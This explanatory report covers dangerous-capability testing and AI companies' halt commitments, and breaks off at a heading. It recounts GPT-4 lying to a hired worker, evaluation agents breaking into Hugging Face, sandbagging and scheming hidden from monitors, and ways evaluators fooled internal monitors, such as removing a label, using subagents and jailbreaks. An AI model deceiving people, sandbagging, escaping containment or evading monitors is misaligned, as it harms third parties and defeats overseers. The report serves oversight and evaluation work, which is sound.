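# Paying for outside tests of dangerous AI capabilities, and the promise to halt when they find danger

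## What dangerous-capability evaluations and halt commitments are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests on their own models and bring in outside testers for part of the work. They have also published safety frameworks, policies that state what they test for and what they will do if they find it. A framework often includes a halt commitment, which is a promise to stop releasing, using or training a model under specified conditions.

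A test for dangerous capabilities protects nobody unless a bad result changes what the company does next. A promise to halt commits the company to such a change, but it does little if nobody measures the capabilities that should trigger it.

### One test, step by step

One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, starts from a threat model, meaning an account of who might do harm with the model and what currently holds them back. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "novice" who wants to create a known biological threat. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.) OpenAI hypothesizes that this person gets stuck in the laboratory because they lack the hands-on knowledge that textbooks leave out and can't work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI therefore measures whether the model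 can troubleshoot laboratory work.

Every later step of the test depends on that hypothesis. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models itself, argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that testers cannot judge risk from scores without detailed risk modelling.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied the tasks, a set of 322 questions written and reviewed by virologists who had doctorates or were working toward one. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

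Two developers can both report a score from SecureBio's virology benchmark after asking their models rather different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a different model, gives results for only the 107 of the benchmark's 279 questions that have no images.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. AISI's methods include rewording the prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools and queries it repeatedly. OpenAI tried various prompting and software set-ups on Astra but still calls its results a lower bound, because someone with more time or the ability to retrain the model might draw out more capability.

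Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even when it knows the answers. To account for this, OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio, which ran its own tests on a pre-release version of Astra, left refused questions out of its score. Testers can also ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. OpenAI used such versions for some of its harder biology tests.

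Astra scored 55.78% on the 322 questions, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio measured 57.8% on its own version of the test. The 36 virology experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds that score to 31% and treats it as roughly the 80th percentile of experts.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI defines its threshold for "High" biological capability in words, as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The 31% is only an indicator of whether a model meets that definition, and OpenAI reads it alongside three other tests.

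| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, though it passed the one for hands-on knowledge only if every refusal counts as a right answer. Some of the human comparisons also rely on few people, such as the 12 scientists who set the bar for unpublished protocols. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. It treats Astra as High as a precaution, and says that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that classification. The scores inform the decision about whether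 a model counts as High, but someone at the company still has to make that judgement.

### Who does the testing

A company's own staff know its model best, but they work for the firm that wants to sell it. OpenAI's experts ran some of the most demanding cyber tests on Astra. They gave it a browser's source code and told it to break in, without suggesting how. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual security measures. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

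Irregular, a security firm that tests models commercially, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can build working attacks, without human help, on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's in-house results pointed to that level. Irregular's were milder, but the two firms used different targets and set-ups, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other.

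The decision was OpenAI's. Under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders oversees the process and recommends what safeguards a model needs. Findings from outside evaluators are used as evidence in that process.

Nonprofits such as SecureBio do similar work, and some also review a company's evidence without necessarily rerunning the tests. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, published such a review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

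Government institutes can draw on what the state knows about threats to national security. AISI has built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could attack a well-defended system. AISI also tested a later saved version of the model, which completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

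AISI believes that no one, including governments, can yet certify a model as safe, because the science is too new. Outside tests provide a snapshot of what a model can do and a check on the developer's claims.

### Four things a company can halt

A company that finds a dangerous capability in a model can hold back its public release, halt internal deployment (the company's own use of the model), stop a training run that is under way, or decline to start the next one. People tend to use words like "pause" for all four, but a company can take any one of these steps without taking the others.

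A model can do harm even if its developer withholds it from the public. The company's engineers can still use it to write code, a thief can steal it, and it can do damage during a test. In the summer of 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A promise about public release would not have prevented this, because the harm came from OpenAI's own testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published that August, accepts that developing and testing models internally carries risks of its own.

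Other kinds of halt leave similar gaps. If a company stops a training run, its staff can still use the versions it has already saved. A company that promises not to start a bigger run can keep improving and selling its current model.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how separate these decisions are, and why the word "paused" alone doesn't make clear which one a company has made. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when it restarted one, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Inside the company, Astra models had to pass alignment tests and an initial period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI planned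 a public release that would limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The written promises differ in the same way. OpenAI's framework bars the company from deploying a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, before a round of rewrites in 2026. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six frameworks had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment alone, Magic and NVIDIA for development alone, and Cohere had neither.

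### From GPT-4 to Seoul

Outside testing for dangerous capabilities came to wide notice with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) access to several versions of the model to test whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. In one trial, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC tentatively concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

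ARC's testing was limited. It could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and it did not test the final version. ARC's evaluation team later became METR. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR describes its early pre-release testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal piloting, and says it had no formal arrangements or access commitments from the companies.

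Later in 2023, companies that signed up to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The risks to be tested included biological and cyber risks and models that copy themselves. The companies also agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the company's current best, and the testing applied to "major public releases". They contain no promise to halt, so a company could find something alarming, report it and still release the model without violating the commitments.

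METR came up with the idea of tying test results to action, and the first company policy built on it appeared in September 2023. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta then published safety policies ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the summit, as Out-Law News reported, governments agreed to build up their own testing capacity, and the UK turned an existing taskforce into the institute that is now AISI.

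The promise to halt became international on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. In the fourth paragraph of the text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", "in the extreme", "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

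This goes well beyond the White House text because it covers development as well as deployment. It also leaves much to the companies, which set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether their own safeguards keep the risk below them. They may change their approach later if they publicly explain why. They have to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and they must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and said that regulation would have to accompany it. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, and METR counted twelve published frameworks.

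People who accept that strong models need testing still disagree about what should come next: company promises that can change with the science, evaluators working inside the companies, or legal duties. Some doubt that release decisions can rest on test results at all. Much of the disagreement depends on two questions that the Seoul text leaves open. The first is how much money, staff, computing, time and access outsiders would need to test every strong model properly. The second is whether a company that has promised to halt would do so when halting is expensive, and how outsiders could tell.

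## The case for company promises that can be revised

The companies that build the strongest models wrote their own promises to halt and can revise them. They argue that they know their models better than anyone else and that testing methods change too quickly for fixed rules. They also argue that a careful company that stops on its own may just hand the lead to a careless one.

### Why developers want room to change the rules

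A developer knows how it trained a model, holds the saved versions and watches its own staff use it. That may be why OpenAI's own cyber tests on Astra pointed to more danger than Irregular's did. But this knowledge is mainly a reason to let the company run tests, and a weaker reason to let it alone decide what the results mean, since it also has the most money at stake.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, includes a record of its revisions since September 2023 that gives some support to the claim that testing changes quickly. The first version committed Anthropic to using 1% of computing for elicitation, keeping a sixfold buffer between its models and a dangerous threshold, and repeating its full assessment after three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the 1% and the buffer and extended the three months to six.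 It explained that the short schedule had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science was too immature to show how large the buffer should be. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often.

These reasons are plausible. But each change also removed or loosened something that an outsider could have checked.

The argument about competitors has had the most effect on the wording of the promises. Anthropic reasons that the risk to society depends on what all the developers do. If one of them pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The argument works only if the rivals wouldn't have stopped too, and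 if the company that keeps going is more careful than they are, which every developer is likely to believe about itself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a more hopeful reason for staying in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company can raise other companies' standards by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Much of his evidence comes from recruitment. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

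Several rivals published safety frameworks within two months of Anthropic's, which gives Amodei some support, although the approaching UK summit gave them another reason to publish. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in front also makes its rivals race harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. If Anthropic's best practices are nowhere near good enough, as thezvi believes, getting other companies to copy them isn't worth the extra speed.

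Anthropic defends its voluntary promises as an interim measure, not as the best long-term answer. In its policy, the company favours having third parties judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, and Amodei's essay outlines legislation on testing, auditing and the pace of development.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. If the model had passed one, Anthropic first had to put in place stronger protections called ASL-3 (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). This requirement was somewhat flexible. If Anthropic couldn't install those protections immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable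 level in the meantime.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the industry should do. For a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that misuse or theft of its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

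The rewrite also dropped the idea of listing specific controls for future, more dangerous models, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its safeguards and lets the developer choose how to support it. This lets engineers use better methods, but it makes a breach harder to identify, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong more easily than about whether a specific control is in place.

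In place of what it removed, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company calls ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments, and on which it grades itself in public. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports the outcome of one goal. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027 to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, or ways round a model's safeguards, that would match everything found by participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and marked the goal complete in October. Because Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, outsiders get information about its progress but no control over it.

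The other new document is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and the riskiest of its internal-only models, and it must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the outcomes were safe.

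The remaining halt commitment is in an appendix and depends on how advanced competitors' models and safeguards are. If Anthropic has or will soon have what it calls a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

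None of this covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation that prompted the rewrite. In cases the appendix leaves out, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose the same dangers anyway, the risk report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' in the report.

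The phrase "highly capable" narrows the promise further. It applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Being able to help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't make a model "highly capable", so discovering this ability wouldn't by itself trigger a promised delay.

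Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February:

- In April it added that it may consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That November it did pause the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- Later in April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers.
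- In May it redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4, from July, cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also clarified that a model doesn't count as "highly capable" if AI is speeding up research dramatically but the overall pace of progress stays constant.

The July clarification may well be sensible, and Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define. But the promised delays for "highly capable" models depend on that definition, so Anthropic can change when it has to halt without amending the halt clause.

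Anthropic plans more revisions, and its October roadmap includes a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to that policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give any notice before that. It could therefore find that a model requires a halt, change the rule and publish the change on the same day. The embarrassment of doing this publicly might deter the company, but the policy wouldn't prevent it.

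Outside reactions to version 3.0 were mixed. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional promise "massive", and argued that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start if it had meant one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, is more favorable. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The two judgements are compatible, because if Anthropic was never going to halt alone, the old text misled people, and the new text still leaves them with less of a promise than they thought they had.

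### The wording now in force

OpenAI allowed for competitors' actions in its safety framework ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as a sharper and stronger set of requirements. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* noted at the time that the new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

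| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A "highly capable" model, combined with either a clear lead over rivals or strong safeguards at every rival that has such a model | A model that reaches High or Critical capability |
| What must stop | Development and deployment, for as long as needed to make a strong safety argument or match rivals' precautions | Deployment of a High model until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk; a Critical model also needs safeguards during development |
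| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | OpenAI, after an internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards |
| Exceptions | The promise to delay while in the lead ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
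| Outside testing | Outside tests "as appropriate"; outside review of a risk report is compulsory if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the trust requests a review | Outside evaluators' findings serve as evidence in the internal process |

OpenAI's text is firmer than Anthropic's on when to hold back a model. It bars deploying a dangerous model, with an exception for competition, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only under certain competitive conditions. Anthropic is more specific about how it will explain its decisions and who has to approve them.

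*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, partly because OpenAI took seriously the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it also said the framework generally left out how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also had conditions for halting in METR's December 2025 comparison, though xAI's applied only to deployment.

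In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of the document dates to 2023, and OpenAI's models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists what OpenAI wanted to strengthen, including monitoring throughout development and safeguards that begin earlier in training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. This is the best recent example for the developers' side, because a company used its freedom to revise its promises to take on an expensive precaution. It did so after its own agents broke into another company, though OpenAI maintains that the breach was not the only reason.

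OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still referred to its April 2025 framework.

Both companies also keep separate documents for meeting legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's and the EU's rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic addresses California's rules outside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. This separation probably makes the voluntary documents easier to revise.

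### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

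The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Under the agreement, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

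That job is narrow, because an auditor could confirm that all of a company's alarms work without asking whether the company should have built the model or what it plans to do when an alarm goes off. The companies promise to fix any problems the checks find, but none of the four layers commits them to holding back a model. The accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments of 2024 about bringing in outsiders, but weaker about halting.

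Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets up no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. In his November essay, Amodei credits the accord with steps similar to his proposal for evaluators with employee-like access, but the accord's auditor clause doesn't mention such access. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

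The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A defender of revisable promises could say the approach is meant to work this way, with companies trying out a practice before governments require it.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework on every criterion and backed each of the 780 scores with quotations and an explanation.

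Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers' standard for halting is stricter than anything in the table above. A framework should set a threshold for a measurable sign of danger and name a measurable level of protection that must be in place when that threshold is reached. If the company can't provide that protection, it should commit to pausing until it can. Most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Several also measure their risk against their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry.

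Outside checks on the frameworks depend on stable commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without clear justification. When a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a record, which is why people can argue about version 3.0 in detail.

The scores measure whether a company has written something down, and it may do more or less than that in practice. Some of the scoring is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. Version 3 might gain marks for its risk reports and lose them for its conditional halt.

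A developer would probably reply that it's unfair to hold a young field to the standards of industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and that companies need discretion while the science is unsettled. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this, writing that low scores may be natural at this stage and that discretion may be pragmatic.

But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Uncertainty about how to test a model may excuse a vague threshold, but companies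 can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without better tests.

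## The case for independent evaluators working inside the companies

Supporters of independent evaluation think a company should not be the only judge of its own models, even when its staff are honest, because a reviewer with no stake in the release is more likely to notice a weak argument.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using some non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and a lot of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was indeed low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

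Some of the relevant evidence came from models the public had never used. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise kept to its old rate. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that it had.

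Most outside evaluators get far less access than METR did. They usually have a few days to send prompts to a nearly finished model.

### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

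With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the replies, and sometimes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Grey-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its workings, such as log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. White-box access opens up everything, including activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

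A company can share information with evaluators about its training data, the tools and settings the model will have when released, its own test results, and its safeguards. The detail can range from just a list of the dangerous topics the company left in or removed from the training data to a full breakdown of that data and complete internal test reports.

Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

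The paper combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table shows what each level would add to SecureBio's virology questions and to a cyber test in which a model attacks a simulated network.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they could learn from the virology test | What they could learn from the cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access with the chain of thought, a helpful-only version and the option to switch off filters; basic information; at least 20 business days | Whether the model got a question wrong because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused | Whether an attack stalled because the model lacked the skill, refused, or ran into a filter |
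| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses and details of the company's test methods | Whether further training on virology raises the score, and how near the model came on questions it missed | Whether training on past attacks gets the model further, and which steps of an attack the filters let through |
| AL3 | AL2 plus white-box access, the filters themselves, a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports; more than 20 business days | Whether activations suggest that the model is hiding knowledge, and what laboratory material it trained on | Whether the model is holding back, whether the company's own agent software makes it more capable, and where the filters are weakest |

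The step from AL1 to AL2 matters most to someone worried about theft, because a thief could retrain a stolen model. AL3 matters more if a model might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The evidence for AL3 comes from models whose developers have published their internals. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

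The paper links its levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It matches AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, and acknowledges that others could read the code differently. The 20 business days come from the code. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, so even the lowest level provides more time than some evaluators got in 2025.

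Companies object that deeper access gives outsiders more to steal. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct some of its parameters. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the model on the developer's servers, logging what evaluators do, and giving them accounts that expire. They believe AL2 is already within reach with these safeguards, and companies have provided parts of it before. AL3 is harder to justify for now, because it carries the greatest risk of theft and its benefits on closed models are untested.

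Evaluators also have material they need to keep secret. If SecureBio gave a developer its unpublished questions, the developer could train its next model on them, even by accident, and the model's scores would no longer be meaningful. Charnock and colleagues discuss tools that could let the two sides work together without showing each other everything. One is the secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment where the developer could load its model and the evaluator its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method a company could use to show that it had run a computation as claimed without revealing the data.

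These tools are still too inefficient for very large computations, and enclaves need all parties online at the same time. The tools also work best when the evaluator knows in advance what to ask, so they suit a fixed set of virology questions much better than a search for weaknesses nobody has thought of.

### What a test of the model can't show

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out because of gaps in how OpenAI contained and monitored them. An evaluator with full access to the model but to nothing else could still have missed those gaps.

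This is the starting point for *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The first assessments would cover whether the company's monitors catch its own AI agents misbehaving, whether its security controls stop agents that the monitors miss, and whether models develop dangerous tendencies during training.

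The best evidence comes from testing monitoring systems. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could largely escape it by changing one setting on its computer to remove the label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The staff member also found that the system missed subagents (extra agents that an agent starts to help with a task) and that simple jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors.

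CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise at OpenAI from July to August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. The researchers found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

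Written answers from a company might not have revealed such problems. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Even if the percentage was right, it could have falsely reassured outsiders.

Evaluators on site are also well placed to examine security controls. Anthropic reports that it confines only some of its internal agents to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Evaluators could check whether the others have enough access that they should be confined too, and could tell a capable model to try to break out of a sandbox the company actually uses. Charnock and colleagues know of no such assessment, so it's unclear how well one would work or whether companies would allow it.

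Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that a model may start to scheme partway through training, appearing to follow instructions while pursuing another goal, and then learn to leave no visible trace of this in its reasoning. A test of the released model would then come too late. The rate at which OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during a single training run meant to make it more capable. OpenAI has also found that Astra, when told to, can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in ways that get past monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

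Some of Apollo's suggestions for dealing with this don't require evaluators to work inside the company. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, and Apollo says they could offer these to evaluators through an ordinary interface at little cost and without delaying a release. As a first step, a developer could run the evaluators' tests itself. That would be cheap, but it would reveal the tests to the developer and leave it overseeing the testing of its own model.

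METR has also learned a lot without working inside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored the models. According to METR's summary of the result in its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing.

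The strongest argument for working on site is that evaluators can more easily pursue questions they hadn't planned to ask. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they asked how the company had put together the data it gave them and requested more. The work was planned for two days and took six. Being on site still didn't give them access beyond what OpenAI had agreed to. They couldn't question the model involved, and an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records.

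### Borrowing from nuclear inspection

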